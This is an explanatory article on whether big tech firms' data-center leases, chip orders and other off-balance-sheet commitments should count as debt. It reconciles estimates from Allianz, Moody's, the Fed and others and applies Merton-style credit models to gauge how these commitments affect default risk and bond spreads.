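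Rounding alone could explain the $60 billion gap, since both totals are approximate. But Allianz may also have used the smaller of Alphabet's two totals for purchase commitments, which differ by $104 billion. Subtracting that amount from Moody's $2.66 trillion leaves $2.56 trillion, which fits the "almost $2.6 trillion" in Analist.nl's account of the study.

Moody's appears to have used Alphabet's wider total for 2025, which was $149 billion at the end of the year. Adding Meta's $131 billion, Amazon's $104 billion and Microsoft's $142 billion gives $526 billion, very close to the $528 billion Moody's reports. Using the $7.7 billion from Alphabet's commitments note instead would give $385 billion. The match is partly luck, because Microsoft's figure was six months old by then and the sum leaves out Oracle.

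The guarantees are the best-supported step because Moody's gives the amount directly. The estimate of the chipmakers' purchases is less certain because a small error in Morgan Stanley's or Moody's purchase total would greatly change the difference between them. The last $170 billion is only a remainder, calculated on the assumption that the two firms counted the same guarantees at the hyperscalers.

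Morgan Stanley's count also matches the Fed's by category, with about $1.1 trillion of leases and $2 trillion of everything else, almost the same as the Fed's lower limits for each. If Nvidia's commitments were already $530 billion, adding them to Moody's count would give $3.33 trillion before including Broadcom. That is still "more than $3 trillion", so the Fed's total cannot show which Nvidia figure is right.

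The Nvidia figure makes it less likely that Allianz's total covers all eight firms in its study. If Allianz had included $530 billion for Nvidia, only $2.07 trillion would be left for the five hyperscalers, which is $590 billion below Moody's figure without guarantees. The difference between Alphabet's two totals could explain less than a fifth of that gap. Allianz's total could cover all eight firms only if Allianz used older accounts for Nvidia or counted much less than the full $530 billion.

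### The gap between the Fed and the ECB

The Fed's and the ECB's samples differ by only one firm, the AI developer Anthropic, and both counts run to the second quarter of 2026. Both banks give only lower limits for their totals, so the true difference between them could be small. If the Fed's total is between $3.1 trillion and $3.3 trillion, as the other counts suggest, the ECB found at least $700 billion to $900 billion more.

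Anthropic's contracts are an obvious possible reason for the gap, because AI developers commit large sums to computing power. But they seem unlikely to explain all of it, since the gap is about as large as all of Alphabet's commitments. The ECB may also have counted more kinds of contract or used higher figures for the chipmakers. Without a breakdown by firm, it would be wrong to treat the difference as Anthropic's commitments.

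Including Anthropic also increases double counting. Suppose Anthropic promises Amazon $50 billion for computing, Amazon orders $30 billion of chips from Nvidia to provide it, and Nvidia orders $10 billion of memory to make the chips. These commitments add up to $90 billion, but the three companies owe only $10 billion to anyone else. A count of the five hyperscalers would include only Amazon's $30 billion.

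The ECB has reason to examine both sides of such contracts because it worries that chipmakers and cloud companies inflate their expected revenue by financing their own customers. In the foreword to the review, Vice-President Boris Vujčić writes that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Adding up all the promises, including those between the eight firms, shows how many payments could fail if demand falls short.

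### What is particular to Allianz's count

All the counts whose contents are known add purchases to data-center leases, as Allianz does. The counts are most likely sums of undiscounted payments, although the November coverage clearly describes only the Fed's that way.

Allianz's panel includes Apple and SpaceX, which do not appear in the counts by Nikkei, Morgan Stanley, Moody's, the Fed or the ECB. Including them makes sense in a study of whether technology bonds pay enough, since an investor can lend to a company that rents few data centers. Allianz leaves out Broadcom, which Morgan Stanley and both central banks include.

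The choice of firms probably affects Allianz's percentage more than its total. If the $2.6 trillion covers only the five hyperscalers, then Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX add nothing to it, but they could still lower a simple average of the firms' debt burdens. In the earlier reconstruction from leases alone, the average increase was about 248 percent for the five hyperscalers and about 155 percent for all eight firms, counting the other three as zero. Allianz's "nearly 150 percent" may therefore depend as much on the firms with few leases as on those with many.

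Allianz's starting figure of $573 billion, for mid-2025, also looks low next to Moody's data. All-Weather Media gives Moody's total for 2023 as $350 billion. If that total had grown at a steady rate to $1.24 trillion at the end of 2025, it would have been about $900 billion in the middle of that year. The actual mid-2025 total was probably lower, because leases grew unusually fast in 2025, perhaps mostly in the second half. If Allianz relied on Alphabet's commitments note, which covered far less in 2025, that would explain both the low starting figure and a final total slightly below Moody's.

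Allianz also adds commitments to debt to get its headline percentage, although the Fed warns that the two are "not directly comparable" because the commitments are undiscounted. The size of the existing debt is uncertain too. EconoTimes reports that the debt of the Fed's seven firms had passed $800 billion by the second quarter, but Lichtenberg quotes Barr as expecting it to do so "before year's end". Barr's version fits better with the $770 billion that Morgan Stanley counted for the same firms.

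## Should these commitments count as debt?

Some of these commitments should count as debt. A long data-center lease is close enough to a loan that a lender should count it at its present value. A chip order due within a year is mostly planned spending. An electricity contract resembles debt only to the extent that the firm would lose money by leaving it. Allianz's increase of nearly 150 percent, which most likely counts only leases, is therefore easier to defend than the claim that the whole $2.6 trillion is hidden debt.

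### The case for counting them

Allianz says that all the commitments "behave like debt", mainly because the payments are contractual and fall due on a schedule. If AI revenue disappoints, the share prices that make the firms look so creditworthy can drop within a quarter, but the firms will still owe the same rent.

The BIS paper, which presents its authors' views and not the bank's, calls the usual data-center arrangement "shadow borrowing". Suppose Larkfield, the firm in the earlier examples, needs a $100 million data center. It could borrow the money at 5 percent and repay it in 15 yearly installments of $9.6 million. Or a separate company could borrow on the same terms, build the data center and charge Larkfield $9.6 million a year in rent for 15 years.

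Larkfield pays the same amounts on the same dates either way. But it reports up to $100 million of debt if it borrows, and none if it rents, at least until the building is ready. The main economic difference is that it owns the building at the end only if it borrowed. (A real landlord would also charge more, to cover its own risk and profit.)

The ECB makes a similar argument about data centers and chips that hyperscalers use but do not own. The owners borrow against the payments hyperscalers have promised, and the ECB calls such commitments "debt-like in economic terms", as Lichtenberg reports. Neither argument applies to an ordinary order for chips that the buyer will own, so they don't justify counting the full $2.6 trillion as debt.

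CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, is one supplier that has borrowed in this way. It earns most of its revenue from multi-year take-or-pay contracts and uses them to support the debt on its data centers. Microsoft is one of its customers. 赵 reports Morgan Stanley's view that such contracts would be very hard to renegotiate if demand fell.

The ECB is less convincing when it warns that, if earnings disappoint, the full debt behind the AI buildout "would gradually be recognised on balance sheets". Leases reach the balance sheet when they start, regardless of earnings. Poor earnings matter more for guarantees, which a company has to record once a payout becomes probable.

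Lichtenberg compares this scenario with Citigroup's decision in December 2007 to take $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books. Citigroup did this to prevent downgrades and fire sales. A hyperscaler has less choice because it has already signed a contract to pay the rent.

### The sceptics' replies

In July, Nikkei's count of $1.65 trillion started the argument over the word "debt". Stanciuc (2026) reported the count in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, under a headline about "the trick that toppled Enron", though she noted that the practice was all legal.

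Leung replied two days later. He writes for Finterm, which sells the financial data tool he used for his fact check, so the article is partly an advertisement. But his figures come from public filings, and he reproduces Nikkei's total almost exactly, with $821.4 billion of leases and $829.2 billion of purchase and construction commitments.

Leung's main argument is that a borrower has already received money and must repay it, whereas under a purchase commitment the seller still has to deliver and the buyer still has to pay, so the payments may never become debt.

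He also concedes that some of the commitments are economically like debt. He rejects the idea that they are optional spending plans, since Nikkei's total excludes anything a company merely hopes to spend. He would call them "disclosed but unrecognized future commitments", which is accurate.

The point about delivery is weaker for leases than for chips, because most landlords will finish their buildings, and a lender estimating what the tenant will owe in 2030 has to allow for that. The fact that the tenant gets a building in return is also a weak reason not to count the lease as debt. A firm that borrows to buy a building gets one too, and nobody subtracts the building's value from its debt.

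Michael Lebowitz, a portfolio manager at RIA Advisors, which manages clients' money, replied to Nikkei just after publishing an article that argued worries about hyperscaler credit were overdone. In his reply, which Advisor Perspectives published, he argues that bond investors read the notes to the accounts too, so market prices already reflect the commitments.

This argument is about bond prices, and Lebowitz does not deny that the commitments are debt. He adds them to the firms' debt and compares the total with shareholders' equity. Meta's ratio rises from 0.36 to 2.08 and Oracle's from about 4 to over 10, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon end up at around 1. He concludes that only Oracle of the five is in trouble.

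The rating agency KBRA (2026) examined leases, supply arrangements, cloud capacity agreements and guarantees at seven firms, and argues that they are too different economically to analyze as one group. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, leaves signed leases out of his totals for funded debt in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, but says the size of these leases shows why reported corporate debt is an incomplete measure.

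Hepp thinks a contract's exit terms matter more than its length, since a ten-year agreement gives a lender little protection if the customer can cancel after 90 days. He was advising investors who lend against such contracts, but his point applies equally to the customer, whose commitment should not count as debt if a lender could not rely on it.

### Three contracts a firm no longer wants

Suppose a firm has signed the three contracts below, and demand for AI then falls so far that the firm no longer wants any of them. It must still pay each one in full. The present values use a discount rate of 5 percent, and the lease is valued as of the handover date.

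| | 15-year lease | One-year chip order | 20-year electricity contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | $1 billion a year | $10 billion, due after six months on average | 1 million megawatt-hours a year at $60 each |
| Total promised | $15 billion | $10 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Present value | $10.38 billion | $9.76 billion | $748 million |
| Loss if someone else takes it over for 40 percent less | $4.15 billion | $3.90 billion | $299 million |
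| Loss if nobody wants it | $10.38 billion | $9.76 billion | $748 million |

The firm can try to sublet the property it leases, but it still owes the landlord the full rent and bears the loss if the subtenant stops paying. Other hyperscalers would probably be trying to sublet in the same slump. The firm could also pay the landlord to end the lease, but the landlord would want a large sum because it has its own loan to repay. The chance of finding a subtenant reduces the firm's likely loss but not the amount it owes, much as the chance of selling a house reduces the likely loss on a mortgage but not the balance.

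A lease differs most from a bond when the tenant goes bankrupt. US law lets a bankrupt tenant abandon a lease on a building and generally caps the landlord's claim for future rent at one year's rent or 15 percent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. If the tenant in the example failed just after the handover, the landlord could claim about $2.25 billion, while a bondholder could claim the whole principal. So a lender should count the full present value of the lease when judging how likely the firm is to default, but much less when estimating how much the lender would recover after a default.

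A firm that no longer wants the chips it ordered might cancel for a fee, resell them or use them in place of a later order. Resale is risky because, as Hepp notes, faster chips displace older ones every two or three years and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. A firm could easily lose a larger share of its money on unwanted chips than on an unwanted building.

An order for chips isn't much like debt, because the firm pays within a year and nobody has lent it anything. If the firm sells a bond to pay for the chips, an analyst who counts both the order and the bond as debt counts the same chips twice. The order belongs in a forecast of the cash the firm needs over the next year.

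Many purchase commitments, including most of Alphabet's, run for much longer than that. If the manufacturer has borrowed against a five-year supply agreement, the buyer's promise supports that loan much as a tenant's lease supports a landlord's. Such an agreement is more like debt than a one-year order is, but less like debt than a 15-year lease, because the buyer will own the goods and finish paying for them much sooner.

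Contracted electricity is usually the easiest of the three to pass on. Unless the plant serves only the data center, the firm can sell the power to the grid at the market price and lose only the difference between that and the contract price.

If the contract lets the firm leave for $150 million, the firm will pay that fee rather than lose $299 million. The part of the commitment that resembles debt is therefore the smaller of the exit fee and the expected loss, which may be close to zero when the firm signs. An analyst who adds $1.2 billion to the firm's debt is assuming that the electricity is worth nothing.

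### What rating agencies add to debt

Rating agencies adjust a company's reported debt before they judge its credit, and they don't all make the same adjustments. Moody's includes leases that have started in its measure of debt and counts the rent as interest expense. It will add the other leases when they start. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Moody's put the hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet deals at $1.2 trillion, more than $820 billion of it for data centers still under construction, and described them as debt-equivalent. Moody's does not yet include these contracts in its main measure of debt.

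Fitch also leaves out leases that have not started, while S&P includes those that are debt in substance, according to Goldman Sachs research summarized in 鲍's *天量资本开支的“来源*. Goldman's analysts think that leaving the leases out may understate both the firms' debt and their future need for cash.

Moody's may, however, be more likely than S&P to count guarantees as debt. IFR (2026) reported that S&P had made no debt adjustment for Meta's residual value guarantee, whereas Moody's was willing to add to debt in such cases.

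S&P does adjust for some other guarantees, assessing each one separately. It told investors that hyperscalers' support for weaker companies had led it to add "obligations that behave like debt even if they're not classified as such", according to Fi-Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*.

Alphabet, for example, has provided about $17 billion in guarantees to support the leases on four data centers that bitcoin miners are building. Each guarantee roughly matches the project's construction debt, takes effect when the lease starts, and shrinks as the debt is repaid. S&P has said it will adjust Alphabet's debt once the guarantees take effect.

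S&P may count such a guarantee after tax, presumably because a payout would reduce the company's tax bill. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, a $100 million guarantee would then add $79 million to debt.

Lebowitz wrote that Moody's and S&P had so far rated the hyperscalers on the strength of their reported balance sheets, and that bond prices could fall if this changed. In fact, both agencies already adjust reported debt, but mostly for leases and guarantees, so a change in how they treat purchase commitments could still surprise investors. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) listed the treatment of contractual commitments among the areas the agency was monitoring.

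### Can the firms pay?

Whether or not the commitments count as debt, the firms must pay for them largely out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests in buildings and equipment. The table shows the commitments in years of operating cash flow. It excludes guarantees, and several of the cash flow figures are estimates.

| Firm | Commitments | Yearly operating cash flow | Years of cash flow |
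|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $471 billion | $183 billion | 2.6 |
| Meta | $517 billion | About $138 billion | About 3.7 |
| Alphabet | $896 billion | Below about $205 billion | More than 4.3 |
| Oracle | About $270 billion | Below about $39 billion | More than 7 |
| All five hyperscalers | About $2,660 billion | Below about $750 billion | More than 3.5 |

Microsoft's cash flow is the actual figure for the year to June 2026. Over that year, its leases that had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion, according to 9fin, a news service for debt investors. The $329.1 billion equals almost 22 months of cash flow, compared with 13 months for the $196.6 billion it disclosed in March. The total is probably still too low, because it uses the June 2025 figure for purchase commitments.

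(The newer lease figure also fits Allianz's claim that Microsoft's debt burden quadruples. Adding $329.1 billion to the $109.3 billion of debt and running leases in the earlier table gives almost exactly four times the starting amount, without any purchase commitments.)

The figures for Meta and Oracle rely on the older Morgan Stanley analysis that 赵 describes, which used filings from around the turn of the year. In that analysis, Meta's commitments were about 1.7 times its expected operating cash flow for the next 12 months, and Oracle's were more than seven times. Meta's commitments were $235 billion at the time, which implies expected cash flow of about $138 billion. They have more than doubled since, so the multiple has too, unless analysts now expect more cash flow.

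The limits for Alphabet and for the five firms together come from S&P's forecasts. S&P expects capital expenditures to exceed operating cash flow at each of them in 2026 and 2027. Alphabet plans to spend at most $205 billion this year, so its operating cash flow should be below that. For the five firms together, S&P had earlier forecast about $750 billion of capital expenditures in 2026.

A firm with a high multiple may still be able to pay, since the payments are due over many years and S&P's forecasts of capital spending already include most of the purchases. But Alphabet's purchase commitments due within a year almost equal its planned capital spending for 2026. If demand weakened, Alphabet could cut very little of next year's spending without breaking or renegotiating contracts.

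Leases are easier to compare with cash flow one year at a time. If the leases that have not yet started ran for 15 years with equal payments, annual rent would equal about 12 percent of current annual operating cash flow at Microsoft and 13 percent at Meta. At Oracle, which had $261 billion of such leases in the older analysis, it would equal at least 45 percent.

The disclosed rent usually leaves out variable charges such as electricity and maintenance, so occupying the buildings will cost more than the disclosed amount. These charges make up 30 percent of Alphabet's total lease costs and about 25 percent of Meta's. A tenant can avoid much of the electricity bill by switching off its servers, but it owes the fixed rent until the lease ends. S&P does not expect the firms' free cash flow to recover until 2029, and many of the leases will have started by then.

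## What does counting them do to the firms' credit quality?

Counting the commitments makes the eight firms look like weaker borrowers, but default stays unlikely. In the models Allianz used, it lowers average credit quality by one or two letter grades and adds only about 10 basis points to the credit spread, or $10,000 a year on $10 million of debt. Allianz Trade also claims that the market has not yet fully priced the risk. The study's published figures support this claim only weakly, although spreads widened sharply in the weeks after the study appeared.

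### Shares as an option on the firm's assets

All three of the study's models build on one that the economist Robert Merton published in 1974. Merton imagined a firm with a single debt due on a set date. If the firm's assets are worth more than the debt on that date, the shareholders repay it and keep the rest. If the assets are worth less, the shareholders hand the firm to the lenders and lose only the value of their shares.

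The shareholders therefore hold something like a call option, a right to buy at a fixed price, because they can "buy" the firm's assets by repaying the debt. The lenders have in effect sold them a put option, the right to hand over the assets instead of repaying, and earn the credit spread in return. Larger swings in asset values make both options more valuable, which is good for shareholders and bad for lenders.

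The distance to default is the number of standard deviations between the firm's expected asset value and the level at which it could not cover its debt:

DD = [ln(V ÷ D) + (μ − σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ × √T)

- V is the market value of the firm's assets today.
- D is the default threshold, which in Merton's model is the full debt due at the end of the period.
- μ is the yearly rate at which the assets should grow. To price a bond, analysts replace it with the risk-free interest rate, r.
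- σ is the volatility of the assets, the standard deviation of their yearly growth.
- T is the length of the period in years, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Merton assumed that growth is normally distributed. The probability of default is then N(−DD), where N(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x.

Nobody can observe V and σ directly, because a firm's assets don't trade as a whole. Analysts work them out from the value of its shares, E, and the volatility of the share price, σ_E, by solving two equations together:

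E = V × N(d₁) − D × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

σ_E × E = N(d₁) × σ × V

Here d₂ is the distance to default with r in place of μ, and d₁ is d₂ + σ√T. For a very safe firm, both N terms are almost 1, so the assets are worth roughly the market value of the shares plus the present value of the debt.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has assets of $1,000 million, with a volatility of 30 percent, and debt of $50 million due in one year. The interest rate is 4 percent. The logarithm of 1,000 ÷ 50 is 2.996, and the growth term is 0.04 − 0.045, or −0.005. Dividing their sum by the volatility, 0.30, gives a distance to default of 9.97.

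An analyst now adds commitments equal to 150 percent of the debt, which brings it to $125 million. The logarithm falls to 2.079 and the distance to default to 6.9. The firm has lost three standard deviations of safety, but its assets would still have to lose about seven-eighths of their value within a year before it defaulted. The formula puts the probability at about one in 430 billion. (Nobody should take such a number literally. It leaves out fraud, war and mistakes in the model.)

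This calculation is a little unfair to the firm because it counts the rent but not the data center the firm gets in return. Adding an asset worth $75 million raises the distance to default to 7.2.

| | Assets | Debt | Asset volatility | Distance to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized debt only | $1,000 million | $50 million | 30% | 10.0 |
| Commitments added to debt | $1,000 million | $125 million | 30% | 6.9 |
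| Leased asset added too | $1,075 million | $125 million | 30% | 7.2 |
| Assets worked out again from the share price | $1,072 million | $125 million | 28% | 7.7 |

The last row follows Merton's method more closely. The analyst keeps the shares at $952 million, their value in the example, because shareholders can read about the leases in the notes. If the firm owes more than its balance sheet shows but has the same share value, its assets must also be worth more. The same swings in the share price are then a smaller percentage of those assets, which lowers the asset volatility.

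So how the analyst treats the leased asset makes only a small difference. The extra asset may offer less protection than it appears to in the table, because a specialized data center would lose value in the same AI slump that would put its tenant in difficulty.

### What the other two models change

KMV was a credit-modelling company, now part of Moody's, that adapted Merton's model for practical use. KMV noticed that firms often survive for a while with assets worth less than their total debt, because much of the debt is not due yet. Its usual default threshold is therefore short-term debt plus half of long-term debt. If $10 million of the firm's $50 million of debt is due within a year, the threshold is $30 million. Adding $75 million of long-term leases raises it to $67.5 million, and the distance to default falls from 11.7 to 9.0.

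KMV also replaced the normal distribution with a record of how many firms at each distance had defaulted. This gives safe firms a small but believable default probability instead of one in 430 billion. Allianz describes its version only as "KMV-inspired", so it may differ from KMV's on either point.

CreditGrades, which the risk-management firm RiskMetrics published with three banks in 2002, allows a firm to default at any time before the end of the period and treats the threshold as uncertain. The threshold is L × D, where D is the debt and L is the share of it that lenders would recover. The standard settings give L an average of 50 percent and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. For a debt of $125 million, the threshold averages $62.5 million but could plausibly be $80 million or more. A firm may therefore be closer to default than it appears from its accounts, so CreditGrades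 produces higher short-term spreads than Merton's model, which puts them near zero.

The uncertain threshold suits off-balance-sheet commitments quite well because outsiders do not know how much a firm would have to pay to leave its contracts.

### Two "notches" or two letter grades

The firms look very safe when only their recognized debt is counted. According to the study, their leverage is between 0.2 and 6.8 percent, which is broadly consistent with ratings from Aaa to A. Meta comes out weaker than its official rating because of its leverage, and Oracle and SpaceX come out weaker than theirs because their share prices are so volatile.

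The leverage range is hard to reconcile with Oracle's debt of more than $130 billion. If that debt were 6.8 percent of Oracle's assets, the assets would be worth over $1.9 trillion, but the company's market value peaked at under $1 trillion in 2025. The study may use a narrower measure of debt, or a default threshold that includes only part of the debt.

Adding the commitments lowers the firms' implied credit quality by "one to two notches" on average, according to Allianz. In its examples, Microsoft falls from Aaa to A and Meta falls from Baa to Ba.

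These notches appear to be whole letter grades. A notch usually means one step on the full rating scale, which divides most letter grades into three. On Moody's scale, Aa1, Aa2 and Aa3 lie between Aaa and A1, so a fall from Aaa to A is between four and six notches. A reader who takes "notches" in the usual sense will greatly underestimate the result for Microsoft. The German-language releases from ACREDIA and Allianz Trade are also ambiguous, because they use "Ratingstufen", which can mean either notches or whole letter grades.

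Meta's one-grade drop could matter more than Microsoft's two-grade drop because it takes Meta from Baa, the lowest investment grade, to Ba, the highest speculative or "junk" grade. Many funds and insurers limit how much junk debt they hold, so if rating agencies also rated Meta Ba, some owners of its bonds would have to sell.

The models and the rating agencies are unlikely to agree soon, because the models rely on share prices and debt and give no separate weight to the cash a business generates. Meta had more cash than long-term debt at the end of June, and could cover its commitments with less than four years of operating cash flow. Rating agencies give a lot of weight to facts like these.

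The study also ranks the eight firms against US corporate borrowers. The strongest is at the 97th percentile and the weakest at the 2nd. The average is near the 62nd, which the study calls "barely better than a median credit", but few of the firms are close to that average. Leaving out the weakest firm raises the average to about the 71st percentile, so an investor who held only the stronger firms would own much better credit than the study's average suggests.

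### Why more debt hardly moves the price

Allianz Trade ran two stress tests. In the first, recognizing leases equal to 150 percent of debt raised the average model spread by only about 10 basis points. In the second, share prices fell by 10 percent, their volatility rose by 10 percentage points and debt rose by 50 percent. This reduced the firms' distance to default by two standard deviations and raised the spread by about 20 basis points, twice as much as in the first test, with a third as much new debt.

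Merton's model gives the spread directly:

s = −(1 ÷ T) × ln[N(d₂) + (V ÷ (D × e^(−rT))) × N(−d₁)]

The table applies this formula to the firm in the worked example, with assets of $1,000 million and debt due in five years.

| Asset volatility | Spread with debt of $50 million | Spread with debt of $125 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Almost zero | 0.35 basis points |
| 40% | 0.35 basis points | 9 basis points |
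| 50% | 6 basis points | 48 basis points |
| 60% | 32 basis points | 134 basis points |

At 30 percent volatility, multiplying the debt by two and a half adds about a third of a basis point. The firm is so far from the threshold that moving the threshold closer changes the outcome in only a tiny fraction of cases. Even in those cases, the assets usually fall just short of the debt, and lenders lose about 16 percent of what they are owed.

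The effect is much larger for a volatile firm. At 60 percent volatility, the same commitments add about 100 basis points, so one such firm could raise an eight-firm average by more than 10 basis points even if the figures for the other seven were unchanged. The study reports "wide dispersion across names". The average of 10 basis points is therefore probably too high for Microsoft and too low for SpaceX or Oracle.

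Debt and volatility also reinforce each other's effect on the spread. Starting from the top left of the table, more debt alone raises the spread to 0.35 basis points, and so does an extra 10 points of volatility. Together they raise it to 9. Leases that barely affect the spread in a calm market could therefore raise it much more in a slump, when share prices swing more and the rent is still due. The study's summary gives no result for a test that combines the full leases with a fall in the market, which would probably be the most useful test.

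The study looks back at mid-2022, when technology shares were falling. The firms had far less debt then but still looked vulnerable in the models. Allianz concludes that volatility and the time horizon matter more than interest rates or the level of share prices.

A longer time horizon raises the spread because assets have more time to fall. In the example with $125 million of debt, the spread is 0.35 basis points over five years and about 4 over ten. Investors also demand a much higher premium on ten-year technology bonds than on five-year ones.

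Lenders gain much less from good news because they are already almost certain of repayment. The study finds that credit spreads would narrow only slightly even if AI earned the profits investors hope for.

### Does the market underprice the risk?

The study compares its models with the market for credit default swaps (CDS), which insure a lender against a borrower's default. The average CDS spread for the eight firms rose from about 22 to about 50 basis points in a year, so the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of debt rose from about $22,000 to about $50,000. The average spread in the study's models rose roughly sixfold once the commitments were included. Allianz concludes that investors have recognized the direction of the risk but not its full size.

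The comparison is weaker than it sounds because it compares growth rates without giving the models' starting level. If the leases alone caused the sixfold rise, the model spread would have gone from 2 to 12 basis points, since the leases add about 10. The market spread rose by 28 basis points over the year and ended at more than four times the model spread, so on these figures the market spread would be too high.

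The study's statement that its models agree with market pricing on most names suggests different numbers. If the model spread on recognized debt was also about 50 basis points, the leases would bring it to about 60, up from about 10 a year earlier. The market spread would then be only about 10 basis points too low. The model spread must have started above 8.3 basis points to end above the market spread.

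Models of this kind also give spreads that are too low for safe firms, a problem economists call the credit spread puzzle. Actual spreads are higher because investors want to be paid for more than the losses they expect. A bond may be hard to sell in a crisis, and defaults tend to come when the rest of a portfolio is doing badly. A firm can also fail suddenly, whereas Merton's model assumes that asset values move smoothly. When a modelled spread starts close to zero, a small absolute increase can make it several times larger.

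Ranking avoids much of this problem. If the models put every safe firm's spread too low, they may still put the firms in roughly the right order. An analyst can then check whether a firm ranked 62nd for quality pays the spread of a firm ranked 80th. The study calls this comparison "the metric to watch". Its public summary gives the average rank for quality but not for spread, so readers cannot yet make the comparison themselves.

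The market figures are also flawed, because a CDS average can understate what bondholders earn by more than the leases add in the models. S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) found in April that Meta's five-year bonds paid up to 37 basis points more than its CDS, and that the gap at Oracle was as large as 50 basis points.

Few of these contracts existed until recently. In February, Treasury & Risk (2026) counted about $895 million of net CDS contracts on Alphabet's debt and $687 million on Meta's. Meta's figure is less than 1 percent of the long-term debt the company reported in June. Such a thin market makes price comparisons with the year before less reliable. Growth in CDS trading may also simply mean that investors are buying more of the debt and hedging it, as Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble* (2025) pointed out.

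The level of 50 basis points is in doubt. Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026), which considers the alarm overdone, describes a CDS basket for the five hyperscalers that had risen from 115 to 162 basis points by early August. If 162 were a simple average of five firms, the average for all eight would be at least 101, even if the other three were at zero. The two figures must therefore differ in weights, dates or contract length. If the higher one is closer to what lenders can earn, the market had priced in much more of the risk than the study implies.

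PIMCO, a bond manager also in the Allianz group, had used Merton's model a few months earlier and was less critical of the market. Karoui (2026), in *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?*, used it to explain why technology shares had done well that quarter while hyperscalers' bonds lagged behind other investment-grade debt. Betting on AI with borrowed money raises the value of the shareholders' call option and the risk of the put option that lenders have sold. The assets may be worth more, but they also have more debt to cover. Karoui doesn't estimate what the spread should be, but he thinks credit investors are "increasingly pricing" this conflict between shareholders and lenders.

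Even a small repricing matters to bondholders. When the spread on a five-year bond widens by 10 basis points, its price falls by roughly 0.4 percent, most of the 0.5 percent that a 50-basis-point spread pays in a year. Subran, Ye and Hernandez Ortiz make the same point about investment-grade bonds in general in *Credit risk relocated, not removed*. The full yield of about 5.2 percent can largely absorb a widening of 30 to 50 basis points, but the extra return for credit risk gives little protection against a widening of 10.

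The study therefore makes a good case that lenders to these firms have little to gain and a fair amount to lose, but it does not show that 50 basis points was the wrong price.

### Spreads since September

ACREDIA said in September that spreads, which had already been rising before the study came out, would probably widen further, and they did. S&P had cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, its lowest investment grade, on 9 July (MUFG, 2026). By the end of July, CDS prices for Oracle, Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX had all reached records, according to Financial News' *Big Techs Sink Under Debt in the 'AI Bonanza'* (2026).

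KSL reported in *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* that Oracle's five-year CDS spread rose 26 basis points overnight to a record 288 in mid-October, five weeks after the study. That is close to the 306 basis points MUFG showed in July for high-yield, or junk, borrowers. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also set records, but at much lower levels. Oracle's spread alone would contribute 36 basis points to a simple average of eight firms, so the group's average now depends heavily on Oracle.

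If lenders recover 40 percent after a default, as CDS traders usually assume, a spread of 288 basis points implies a yearly default probability of about 4.8 percent, or roughly 21 percent over five years. The true probability should be lower, because the spread also pays sellers of the insurance for bearing the risk. In March, S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) explained that wider CDS spreads mean investors want more compensation, not that default is near.

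CoreWeave, which supplies computing power, fared much worse. Its CDS spread passed 1,000 basis points. Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes The Economist's estimate that this implied a more than 60 percent chance of default within five years. The yield on CoreWeave's five-year bond had risen from 10 percent in July to 15 percent.

These moves are in the direction the study forecast, but they are weak evidence that investors had overlooked the commitments. KSL attributes the October jump to doubts about how soon AI spending will turn into profits and whether heavily indebted firms can pay their interest. Share prices were also falling, and in all three models that widens spreads even if a firm signs no new leases.

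The supply of bonds is another likely cause. The Bank of England expects AI-related issuance by hyperscalers to more than double this year and exceed $305 billion, about 8 percent of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In Baird-Remba's *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (2026), credit strategists say this borrowing strains investors' portfolios, partly because the firms give little warning of it. Many investors limit how much they lend to any one company or industry. As they approach those limits, they ask for a higher spread, even if they think the borrower is as safe as before.
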